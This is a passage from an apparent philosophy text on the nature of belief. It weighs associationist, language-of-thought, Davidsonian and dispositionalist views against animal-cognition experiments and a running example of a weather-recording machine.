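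Artificial networks have made it more plausible that systematicity can come from training. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on many small, related tasks that gave them practice in learning how expressions combine. The networks could then interpret new combinations of familiar elements about as systematically as people do. They still failed when the correct output was longer than any in their training, which suggests that a system can be systematic without being productive. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after similar practice on only about as much child-directed speech as a child might hear, networks could learn a new word from a single example. Critics had thought associative theories couldn't explain this ability either.

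A defender of Fodor can reply that a network may carry out a symbolic program, as a silicon chip can, so Lake and Baroni's networks may have become systematic by acquiring something like inner sentences. The networks' performance alone can't rule that out. The defender can add that the networks' success depended on a special course of training, while every normal human being is systematic. But humans also get plenty of relevant practice. Children hear about both dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs, and no child has been raised hearing about only one of the two.

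If systematicity comes from training, it can come in degrees. The hillside machine with a variable for wind and calm could apply what it had learned about one to the other, but it still couldn't reverse the order of wind and rain, so it would be systematic only over a very small range. The philosopher Gareth Evans set a much higher standard, on which someone can think that a is F only if they can think the same of anything else they can think about. The systematicity argument doesn't establish that standard, because it infers inner structure from systematic thinking and so applies only to creatures that think systematically. Denying all beliefs to a less systematic creature requires Evans's standard, or something like it, as a separate premise.

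### Whether an association can be true

Thinking of SALT tends to make people think of PEPPER. This link doesn't represent salt as being any particular way, so it can't be correct or mistaken. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, relies on this point, which we can set out as an argument:

1. Every belief is true or false.
2. A state is true or false only if it predicates something, which means that it represents something as being some way.
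3. An association is only a tendency for one state to activate another, and it predicates nothing.
4. So no association is a belief.

Associationists face what philosophers call the problem of predication. They have to explain how thinking that birds fly, which is a single thought, differs from having the concept BIRDS regularly trigger the concept FLY, which may only be two thoughts in a row.

The same contrast appears in reasoning. Someone who believes that the weather is bad, and that if the weather is bad the game is off, can conclude that the game is off. The same rule leads from the beliefs that an apple is wax, and that if it is wax it is inedible, to the conclusion that it is inedible. In *Non-Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a step as an inference only if it is produced by a rule like this, which applies to the form of the thoughts rather than their subject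 matter. The hillside machine's link from its dark-wind-rain node to its rain node is not such a rule, because it connects only those two nodes.

Conditionals also work in one direction, whereas associations, in principle, work in both. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 shown too briefly to notice sped up their response to 8, but an 8 didn't speed up their response to 3. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because the sentence also puts 3 before 8, and associationists have long known that the order of learning affects recall; for example, "salt" brings "pepper" to mind more readily than the reverse.

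The link in the hillside memory doesn't work as a conditional. It is stronger from rain to dark, windy mornings than in the other direction, because all 30 rainy days had been dark and windy, while only 30 of the 40 dark, windy days brought rain. A person who believed only that dark and windy mornings lead to rain couldn't conclude from rain that the morning had been dark.

The truth-value argument shows at most that associations are not beliefs. To conclude that beliefs are inner sentences, one would also have to show that only sentences can attribute properties to things, and maps are an obvious possible counterexample.

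### Hume's alternative

Some associationists more or less identified belief with association. In 1829, James Mill explained belief as an association too strong to break. His son John Stuart Mill objected that the difference between believing something and merely imagining it was fundamental and couldn't be explained this way. The truth-value argument is another objection to James Mill's account.

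David Hume's theory is harder to refute. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume defined a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". Impressions are perceptions and feelings, and ideas are the fainter copies of them that people use in thinking. When someone sees a dark sky and feels the wind, these impressions bring to mind the idea of rain, which experience has associated with them, and give it some of their force. The belief that it will rain is this forceful idea, not the association that produced it.

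Hume can therefore accept that an association has no truth value, as long as a lively idea of rain can have one. He denied that every judgment joins two ideas. He thought we have no separate idea of existence, so judging that something exists is just conceiving of it in the lively way. "It will rain" fits this theory unusually well, because "it" doesn't name anything and the belief seems to be little more than a lively idea of rain in the near future.

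A modern theory of learning shows one way in which such an idea could be wrong. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, an animal learns from the difference between what it expects and what happens. For a single cue, the rule is

change in expectation = learning rate × (outcome − expectation).

Suppose rain counts as 1 and sun as 0. An animal's expectation of rain after dark skies and wind is 0.75, and its learning rate is 0.1. A dry afternoon lowers the expectation by 0.075, and a wet one raises it by 0.025. If it rains on three in four such days, the expectation will hover around 0.75. The model also explains why, once a rat has learned that a light predicts a shock, it learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The rat already expects the shock, so there is no error to learn from.

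An animal like this compares one of its states with the weather and corrects the state when the two don't match. That gives us some reason to call the state mistaken on a dry afternoon, even if it contains no sentence. The hillside memory makes no such comparison. If it recalls rain and the afternoon is sunny, it adds one to the count for dark-wind-sun, as it would have if it had recalled nothing.

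Hume's theory still has serious gaps. A person can calmly believe that it will rain, or vividly picture a flood without believing that one is coming, so liveliness in the ordinary sense can't be what makes an idea a belief. The theory also has trouble with negation. The belief that it won't rain isn't a lively idea of sun, because it would be true on a dry, overcast afternoon. And the thought that a is north of b needs a subject and a predicate, even if the idea of rain doesn't.

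### Mandelbaum's test

If associations and beliefs are different kinds of state, they should change in different ways, and Mandelbaum uses this to test which kind a given state is. An association should weaken when one of the two things keeps occurring without the other (extinction). If it links a thing to a good or bad feeling, it should also weaken when the thing occurs with the opposite feeling (counterconditioning). Argument should make no difference, and offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper wouldn't work either. Someone who got sick after eating poisoned lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may later feel ill at its smell despite knowing that the fish was not to blame. A belief, by contrast, can change as soon as a person learns something relevant.

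If argument changes a state directly, the test shows that the state is not a mere association. The test cannot rule out belief when argument fails, because people can be stubborn.

Mandelbaum applies the test to implicit bias, in which people respond more favourably to one group than to another without intending to. Most psychologists have explained it by associations. A common measure compares how quickly people sort words or pictures when a group shares a response key with good words and when it shares one with bad words. In 2006, Gregg and colleagues used this measure with two fictitious tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants went through 240 rounds in which one tribe appeared with words like "barbaric" and the other with words like "benevolent". Others were only told to suppose that one tribe was peaceful and civilized and the other savage. Both sets of participants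 then showed the same bias to the same degree.

In a further experiment, participants who had only supposed these things learned that two new tribes were equivalent to the old ones and showed the same bias towards the new tribes. The researchers also tried to remove the biases. Counterconditioning didn't work. Asking participants to suppose that the good tribe was really the bad one weakened their bias but didn't eliminate or reverse it.

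Mandelbaum concludes that the participants had formed unconscious beliefs with sentence-like structure, such as NIFFITES ARE BAD. He argues that if the biases were associations, 240 pairings should have produced a much stronger bias than a single instruction.

An associationist could reply that the word "savage" already has strong associations for most people, so one sentence may be enough to attach them to a tribe, and that the 240 pairings may have reached their full effect early on. The result for the new tribes could come from a chain of associations from the new name to the old name to the bad feeling. It is also odd to infer belief from an instruction to suppose something, since people can suppose things they don't believe. Mandelbaum thinks people acquire beliefs automatically, even ones they don't endorse, but that theory is itself disputed.

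Mandelbaum discusses another experiment that is harder for associationists to explain. In 2005, Gawronski and colleagues taught people to dislike a stranger in a photograph and then told them that this stranger disliked someone else. If feelings added up, the participants should have disliked the other person too. Instead they tended to like that person, on the principle that my enemy's enemy is my friend. Inhibition could explain why the dislike didn't spread, but not why participants came to like the other person.

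Even so, showing that a bias is more than an association doesn't show that it is a belief. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* accepts Mandelbaum's point that mere associations can't explain some of the data, but denies that implicit attitudes are beliefs, because they affect behaviour less systematically than beliefs do. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, argues that implicit biases are mental images. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, thinks that if there are genuinely non-associative ways of changing bias, they would refute both the associative view and its recent rival.

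Melnikoff (2025) provides newer evidence against a purely associative account of quick reactions. Many psychologists had thought that automatic evaluations rely on "model-free" learning, which takes little computation and stores how well things have turned out, and that only deliberate evaluations use a "model-based" method, which works out what would lead to what. Melnikoff found that model-based methods shape both. But a model of what leads to what need not consist of sentences, so the result supports Mandelbaum's criticism of associationism more than his alternative.

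We can try the test on the hillside machine. Extinction works, but slowly. The machine has recorded 30 rainy afternoons and 10 sunny ones after dark, windy mornings, so it will need 21 more such mornings with sunny afternoons before it recalls sun instead of rain. Now suppose a garden sprinkler caused 25 of the 30 rain readings, and its owner has removed it. A person who learned this would stop expecting rain at once, since it had really rained on only 5 of the 40 afternoons. The machine cannot use this information. If it keeps raining after one in eight dark, windy mornings, the machine will need about 28 more such mornings, on average, to stop recalling rain.

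By Mandelbaum's standard, then, the machine has an association. It responds to one kind of evidence, since every dry afternoon counts against rain, but it does not respond to evidence that its past readings were misleading.

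## The view that belief needs language, and the evidence from animals

To stop expecting rain after learning about the sprinkler, a person has to realize that the earlier readings were misleading. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from discoveries like this one that only a creature with a language can have beliefs. He meant a language for talking to others, and he didn't require inner sentences. Finding a language of thought in a chimpanzee's brain wouldn't by itself have persuaded him that the chimpanzee believed anything.

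### Davidson's argument

Davidson developed the argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Its main steps are:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many related ones.
2. A creature with beliefs can be surprised when one of them turns out to be false.
3. To be surprised, it must be aware that it believed something false, so it needs the concept of a belief.
4. Only a creature that communicates in a language can have that concept.
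5. So only a creature with a language has beliefs.

Davidson introduces the first step with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs toward an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up at the branches. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

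Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, and could explain the difference. Nothing the dog does seems to support one description of its belief over the other. Even the belief that the cat is in a tree seems to require further beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson had no fixed list of these, but thought that without many of them there would be no reason to say that the belief was about a tree.

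One could avoid describing the tree by saying that the dog believes, of that object, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog would still need some way to pick out the object.

The second and third steps depend on a distinction between being surprised and being startled. A bang can startle a baby that had no expectations about noise. Someone who is surprised to find no coin in their pocket notices a contrast between what they believed and what they now believe. For Davidson, noticing that contrast is having a belief about a belief. The animal in Rescorla and Wagner's model comes to expect rain less after a dry afternoon, but it need not have any thought about its expectation.

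To support the fourth step, Davidson compared a creature without language to someone bolted to the ground, who could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because measuring the distance takes sightings from two places. Similarly, he thought, two creatures that react to the same object and to each other's reactions have a way to separate how the object is from how it seems to either of them. He thought they must also talk to each other to have the concept of truth. The whole conclusion depends on this step, but he admitted in "Rational Animals" that he couldn't prove there was no other way to acquire the concept, only that he couldn't think of one.

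### Where critics break the chain

The problem with the oak may show only that English is too precise to report what a dog believes. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the dog could believe something by ruling out the worlds in which the cat is on the ground or somewhere behind the dog. It need not have a view about which tree is the oldest, just as Stalnaker's child could half believe that Daddy is a doctor. An experimenter could also narrow down the content of the belief by leading the dog away and bringing it back from the other side. Whether it returned to the same trunk or went to the nearest tree would be evidence of how it picks out the tree.

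The philosopher Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, accepts that an animal acting for reasons needs several connected states and must be able to make mistakes. But she thinks animals can meet both conditions within "islands of practical rationality". An animal might reason well about food or rivals but be unable to apply the same skill to anything else. On this view, the network in the first step can be small and local, and the dog doesn't need to know that trees burn.

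The third step is more vulnerable. Malcolm's dog is wrong about the cat, whether or not it could realize this. It takes a further argument to show that believers must know they can be wrong, and it isn't obvious why a creature should need to think about its beliefs to have them.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the phrase "concept of belief" changes meaning between steps of the argument. If having the concept means being able to think of beliefs as states that represent propositions and can be true or false, then the concept may well require language, but young children seem to believe many things before they have it. If having the concept takes only some sense that things may not be as they seem, then believers may well need it, but it is much less plausible that it requires language. Roskies concludes that at least one premise is false on any single reading, and that the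 conclusion doesn't follow if the reading changes between premises.

Some evidence suggests that apes have the weaker sort of concept. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead of whatever was in it. The chimpanzees accepted the offer more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. They also adjusted their choices when they learned what was in the other cup. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when new evidence contradicted equally strong old evidence, apes looked again, starting with the place they had originally believed was correct.

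Davidson could reply that having a weak expectation isn't the same as thinking about one. A machine could take the certain reward whenever its strongest expectation fell below some threshold, without having the concept of a mistake. These results count against him only if the best explanation of them is that the apes recognize they might be wrong.

Anyone who denies that animals have beliefs has to say what they have instead. Danón (2026) surveys several proposals in *Animal Thought*. The philosopher Michael Dummett credited animals with "proto-thoughts", which are tied to what they are perceiving and doing at the time, and are correct or incorrect depending on whether the action succeeds. Ruth Millikan thinks that many animals, perhaps all, have only "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it. A creature with ordinary beliefs and desires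 must combine the two to work out what to do, but an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations skips that step, because its representation of food already directs it to eat. Experiments can test for this difference.

### Rats, chicks and the two criteria for intentional action

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a test that they had proposed in 1990. They think that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if the action meets two criteria:

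- The animal acts because it believes that the action causes access to some outcome (the belief criterion).
- The animal acts because it desires that outcome (the desire criterion).

An experimenter can test the first criterion by changing whether the action produces the outcome, and the second by changing how much the animal values the outcome. If the behaviour doesn't adjust, something other than a belief and a desire is probably driving it.

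The best-known test of the desire criterion is a devaluation experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, while a second kind arrived whether they pressed or not. Then, with the lever removed, the experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the lever food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats had access to the lever again, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had become ill after eating the lever food pressed less than the others.

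Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference between them. Because no food arrived in the final test, the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to draw on two things they had learned separately: what the lever produced, and what that food had done to them.

The result rules out the simple association proposed by the oldest account of reward learning, in which food strengthens a link from seeing the lever to pressing it, and the animal stores nothing about the food itself. A rat that learned this way would at first keep pressing, however ill the food had made it. The result is also hard to explain by a single pushmi-pullyu state, because the food lost its value for the rats while they kept the information about how to get it.

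But an association between pressing and food could produce the same result. A sequence memory that had stored press-pellet and pellet-illness would also stop pressing if its designer added a rule to avoid any act that leads it to recall illness. Devaluation therefore shows that rats store what follows what and use it to guide action, but not that they store it as the proposition that pressing causes food.

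After long training, though, rats often keep pressing for food that has made them ill. Blaisdell (2008) lists devaluation among the tests that separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. Presumably some of people's actions are also habits, while others depend on what they believe.

The test can also miss a real belief or desire. According to Heyes and Dickinson, experiments in the late 1980s found that making hungry rats thirsty changed how hard they worked for sugar water only if they had already had the chance to consume sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might have concluded from the other rats' unchanged effort that they had no relevant desire, when they had never learned what sugar water was worth to a thirsty rat.

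For the belief criterion, Heyes and Dickinson discuss an experiment with chicks. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, placed 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup, which moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 control chicks the cup moved half as far as the chick did. For the other 20 it moved twice as far. Suppose the cup starts at a distance d, and the chick walks a distance x towards it. The gap is then

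d + x/2 − x = d − x/2 for a control chick, and
d + 2x − x = d + x for an experimental chick.

A control chick reaches the food after walking 2d. An experimental chick that walks towards the food drives it further away, but if it turns round and walks a distance x the other way, the gap shrinks to d − x, so the cup catches up with it after a distance d. In principle, the experimental chicks had the shorter walk. The control chicks did well, but the experimental chicks kept approaching the cup and got to the food only about 30 per cent of the time.

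If a chick approached because it believed that approaching gets it to food, its failures should have changed that belief. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the sight of the cup simply draws the chick forward. Their critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that succeeding 30 per cent of the time might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the stimulus. When the pecking died out, the food returned, and then the pecking did too. The pigeon went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials. It got food only when it didn't peck, and getting food made it start pecking again. A belief that pecking brings food would explain this pattern poorly, whereas an association between the stimulus and food predicts it.

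This argument is stronger on why the pigeon pecks than on what it believes. The chick might believe that there is food in the cup without knowing how to reach it. Heyes and Dickinson answer that nobody can tell whether a state has any content for the animal unless it can produce behaviour that makes sense given that content. It is fair to ask for such evidence, but an animal might still have a belief that an experimenter can't detect. Their account also has difficulty with the belief that it will rain, since that belief isn't about the effects of any action.

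The hillside machine does nothing about the weather yet, so it can't pass or fail the test. Suppose its owner connects it to a hatch that closes whenever the machine recalls rain, to protect contents that rain would spoil. If the owner then replaces the contents with plants that need water, the machine will still close the hatch, because nothing in it represents what closing the hatch is for.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

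In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda could learn that they were wrong about where food was, which is different from learning that a food makes them ill. An experimenter hid food in one of several containers and gave a chimpanzee evidence about where it was. The chimpanzee chose a container, received more evidence, and could then choose again. Each of the five experiments involved 15 to 23 chimpanzees.

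| Experiment | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sight of food in one container, a rattle from the other, in either order | Chimpanzees switched more often when the weaker evidence came first |
| 2 | A rattle from one container, crumbs near the other, in either order | The same |
| 3 | Sight of food in one container, a rattle from a second, nothing for a third; the experimenter then removed the first | Chimpanzees mostly chose the one that had rattled |
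| 4 | After the first choice, either the same rattle again or the sound of a second piece of food dropping in | New evidence changed their choices more often than repeated evidence |
| 5 | The evidence for the chosen container turned out to be misleading, or did not | Chimpanzees switched more often when it was misleading |

A rattle was the weaker evidence in the first experiment and the stronger in the second. The chimpanzees therefore weren't just following a rule to trust or ignore rattles. They seem to have compared whatever evidence they had.

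The fifth experiment had a visual and an auditory version. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen, which left the original evidence intact. In the auditory version, a container rattled and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't.

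*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a conference abstract on this research, reports chi-squared values for three of the experiments. The first two, with 15 chimpanzees, gave 14.03 and 20.52 for the effect of order. The fifth, with 22 chimpanzees, gave 16.27 for the difference between misleading and intact evidence. All three values are far above 3.84, the threshold in Wu's test for chunks. The effect in the fifth experiment didn't differ detectably between sight and sound (0.11).

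Jan Engelmann, the senior researcher, said in *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as common as others, which would put the figure nearer 70 per cent.

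Schleihauf and colleagues compared the choices with a formal model of rational belief revision, which predicts that an animal will keep its first belief when the evidence for the alternative is weaker and give it up when that evidence is stronger. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows why. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in container A or container B. Let a be how many times more likely the evidence for A is if the food is in A than if it isn't, and let b be the same for B. Then

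odds of A against B = a / b.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rattle has a strength of 4 as evidence of food, the sight of food 20, and crumbs 2. If a chimpanzee hears a rattle from A, the odds favour A by 4 to 1 and it should choose A. If it then sees food in B, the odds favour B by 20 to 4 and it should switch. If it gets the same evidence in the opposite order, it should stick with B. Now suppose that it hears a rattle from A and sees crumbs near B. The odds favour A by 4 to 2. Then a stone comes out of A. The stone would have rattled whether or not there was also food in A, so the strength of the rattle falls to 1. The odds now favour B by 2 to 1, so the chimpanzee should switch to B even though it has learned nothing new about B.

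### What an associative account can still explain

An associative account can explain the first two experiments fairly easily. Suppose an animal associates the sight of food with getting food more strongly than it does a rattle, and a rattle more strongly than crumbs. If it goes to the container with the strongest association, it will behave just as the model predicts. Engelmann himself thinks many other animals would pass these two experiments. The third adds little, because a rattle is more strongly associated with food than no evidence is. In the fourth, the chimpanzees may have become used to the repeated rattle, while the sound of a second piece dropping in may have signalled more food.

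The fifth experiment is harder to explain this way. The stone had an effect that the leaf did not, so the result can't be explained by chimpanzees losing interest in any container that held something inedible. A better associative explanation is that they had often heard stones rattle but never leaves. If they remembered many cases of a rattle paired with a stone and many of a rattle paired with food, seeing a stone after hearing a rattle could stop them from recalling food. To explain the visual version, they would also need a history of being fooled by pictures of apples. This explanation is possible, but it relies on the chimpanzees happening to have had the right experiences for each version, whereas sensitivity to misleading evidence would explain both.

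The hillside machine failed a similar test with the sprinkler, whereas the chimpanzees appear to have discounted evidence they already had. The chimpanzee result distinguishes belief from association better than any other animal result.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence "metacognitively", that is, by thinking about their own thinking. Philosophers distinguish evidence that a belief is false, such as an empty box where you expected a toy, from evidence that your grounds for the belief were bad, such as the stone. Responding to the second kind seems to require identifying your earlier evidence and judging it misleading. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) argues, however, that a creature could learn to do this before it can form thoughts about its own thoughts. Full human reflection, in which people give reasons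 for what they believe, could then develop from this simpler ability.

Both readings raise a problem for Davidson's argument. If the chimpanzees think about their evidence, they have something like the concept of a mistake without a language, and the fourth step fails. If they don't, they can still respond to evidence that they were misled, so the third step looks unnecessary. Davidson could say that their states aren't beliefs in either case, but he would then need a different explanation of why they choose as they do.

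Failure on this kind of test is weak evidence that a creature lacks beliefs. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs with two informants on screens, only one of which reliably indicated where a reward was. The informants switched behaviour twice, so the participants had to work out which one to trust. All three groups reacted to the unreliability, but unselectively, and few people would conclude from this that a child of two and a half has no beliefs.

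The chimpanzee results also don't settle exactly what a chimpanzee believes. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*) that the results suggest a complex awareness, but he is agnostic about its content. Chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. Malcolm's problem therefore remains, but in a milder form, because a chimpanzee that switches containers evidently takes the food to be in one place rather than another, whatever else its thought includes.

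### Whether animals remember the order of events

So far we have assumed that an animal could store a dark sky, wind and rain as an ordered group, much as the hillside machine does. Some researchers doubt that any animal except humans can do this reliably. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals made systematic mistakes, such as confusing a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, sometimes even after thousands of trials.

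The explanation they favour is that animals keep a separate trace of each stimulus, which fades with time, and no record of the order as such. Suppose a trace loses half its strength by the time the next stimulus arrives. After A then B, the animal has a trace of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. After B then A it has the reverse. We can measure how different two experiences are to such an animal by adding up the differences between their traces:

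| Comparison with A then B (A = 0.5, B = 1) | Traces | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A = 1, B = 0 | 1.5 |
| B then A | A = 1, B = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B alone | A = 0, B = 1 | 0.5 |

An animal that remembers stimuli only as fading traces should find it easiest to tell the sequence A-B from A alone and hardest to tell it from B alone. It can still learn to tell A-B from B-A, but only from how strong each trace is. An animal whose memory records order should find all three distinctions about equally easy.

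Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, ran the first explicit test of this hypothesis on apes other than humans. Four bonobos saw two colours in turn on a screen, for a second each. They had to press one button after A-B and another after A-A, B-A or B-B. After an average of 2,370 trials, they answered between 46 and 52 per cent of the final trials correctly, depending on the sequence, when guessing would give 50. Five students doing almost the same task averaged 79 per cent after about 22 trials.

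The bonobos also forgot single colours quickly. Two of them learned to pick whichever of two coloured squares matched one they had just seen. With no delay, they were right 85 and 88 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 58 and 57 per cent after five seconds, and after ten seconds neither did detectably better than chance.

One of the bonobos, Kanzi, was right on 61 to 63 per cent of all trials for each sequence, so he had probably learned something. Lind and colleagues also tried to test the trace explanation directly by varying how long each of two pictures stayed on the screen. The model predicts that an ape will tend to pick the picture with the stronger trace, but the durations had no detectable effect on the apes' choices. The experiment is good evidence that bonobos are bad at this task, but it does little to explain why.

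In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) suspected that the task was too arbitrary, since nothing about blue followed by yellow makes one button the right one. In their version, an experimenter put a ball of paper towel and some food into an opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it stopped the food from falling through into a closed box, so the order had a physical consequence. Of 13 chimpanzees, seven got through the training. None passed the main test within 300 trials, though one passed after 324. Too few chimpanzees completed the version without the causal connection to compare the two versions.

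In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that almost every chimpanzee failed the task, so the results are hardly evidence of a good memory for sequences. That seems right about the chimpanzees. But Reindl and colleagues also found that children struggled until the age of 10 or 11 when the order had no causal connection to the reward. Since younger children have a great many beliefs, a creature can evidently have beliefs and still do badly with arbitrary sequences.

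None of this shows that animals can't learn to expect rain. An unordered memory of a dark sky and wind could be enough, and Lind and colleagues accept that animals can form other kinds of long-term memory. Weighing evidence doesn't require remembering order, because a / b is the same whichever evidence came first. The chimpanzees in Uganda had to remember what they had seen and heard, but not in what order. The best candidates for believers without language may therefore have poor memory for sequences, while the hillside machine keeps an excellent record of order but can't learn that its readings were misleading.

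## The view that belief is a pattern of behaviour and reaction

In Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey allowed that people can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, as long as they mean only that it avoids such caterpillars because it has felt ill after eating them. A belief in this sense consists of what the chicken does and requires no language or inner sentence.

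Behaviour isn't obviously about anything, so this account has to explain how a belief gets its content. Ramsey suggested that actions amount to a belief that p if they are useful when p is true and not otherwise. For example, avoiding certain caterpillars is useful to a chicken if, and only if, they are poisonous, because if they are harmless the chicken just misses a meal. Avoiding them therefore amounts to believing that they are poisonous. Such a belief is true if p is true, and therefore if the actions are useful.

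This formula leaves the content rather vague. Avoidance would be just as useful if the caterpillars contained no poison but carried a dangerous parasite, so "harmful to eat" fits the chicken's behaviour better than "poisonous". The formula also depends on an unexplained idea of what is good for the chicken. Ramsey thought an exact analysis would be very difficult, and went on to discuss beliefs that people express in words.

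Even with those beliefs, Ramsey thought that causes and effects mattered most. In his view, disbelieving "it will rain" and believing "it will not rain" are the same attitude because they have many of the same causes and lead to the same behaviour. Very roughly, a believer acts without regard to the possibilities that the belief rules out. Four of the eight kinds of day on the hillside are rainy. By Ramsey's standard, a creature that made all its plans as though those four couldn't happen would believe that it won't rain, even if nothing inside it stood for "not".

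### Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism

Avoiding one kind of food is a very narrow pattern of behaviour. Gilbert Ryle, whom Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thought that beliefs are tendencies to do "things of lots of different kinds". Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin will skate warily, warn other people and shudder at the thought of falling in.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, works this idea out in detail. A disposition is a tendency to enter some state when some condition holds. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water, and it is soluble even while it sits in a jar. People associate a cluster of dispositions with each belief, much as they do with a trait like being hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The cluster includes three kinds of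 disposition:

- behavioural ones, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer
- phenomenal ones, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer
- cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is beer in the house

For Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to match the cluster of dispositions closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. How close the match must be depends on the situation and on why someone is asking.

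People often fail to act on what they believe, so the account has to allow for some failures. Joe may be too stingy to admit that he has beer. He still believes it is there, because he would fit the rest of the pattern again as soon as his thirsty guest left. If he denied having beer with no motive for lying and no misunderstanding, we would expect him to depart from the pattern in other ways too, and would conclude that he didn't know about the beer.

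Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer. He has some of the dispositions associated with believing that there is beer in his fridge and lacks others. Schwitzgebel thinks that in such cases it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that he lacks it. On his view, once we have described Joe's dispositions, there is no further fact to discover. Schwitzgebel treats forgetting, gradual learning and self-deception in the same way.

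Older attempts to reduce belief to behaviour ran into a problem that Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Beliefs produce action only together with desires, so nobody can say what a belief leads to without mentioning other mental states. Schwitzgebel accepts this and therefore includes tendencies to enter other mental states in his clusters. He hopes a complete theory could define all these states at once, by their places in a network that ends in behaviour and experience.

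### The case against stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions describe what people do without explaining it. Schwitzgebel's fullest reply is a chapter in *The Nature of Belief*, a 2026 collection he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong. In the chapter, he attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, the view that a believer normally has a separate stored representation for each belief, and that particular representations combine to cause each action.

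An excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), describes a woman called Cynthia who has a few bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and so on. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, with ten options for each, she has a billion of them. Storing even 1 per cent of these separately would take ten million representations.

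The usual answer is that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. But people can quickly derive things they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can work out in a moment that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but few believed it before they did the sum. Schwitzgebel also doubts that any experiment could distinguish Cynthia's core beliefs from her derived ones.

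The chapter raises two related problems, which Schwitzgebel calls causal specification and indiscrete belief. The first is that when Cynthia gets up for a beer, a representationalist has to suppose that some exact set of her many near-identical representations caused her to do so. The second is that beliefs can come and go by degrees, which is hard to model with representations that are either stored or not.

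These problems are serious for a theory that matches stored sentences to beliefs one by one, but less so for a theory on which people store a richer representation, such as a map. Schwitzgebel thinks, though, that similar questions arise about which parts of the map are used. The example of 112 is also awkward for a dispositionalist. Someone who knows the rule is already disposed to give the right answer after a moment's thought, and the dispositionalist has to say that this disposition isn't enough of the pattern to count as belief.

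An engineer can see that the hillside machine's store contains only four sequences and their counts. The counts imply any number of propositions, such as that more than five dark mornings led to rain, or that more than six did. Nothing in the store marks any of these as beliefs. A dispositionalist would ask which of them affect what the machine does.

### Conscious experience and belief*

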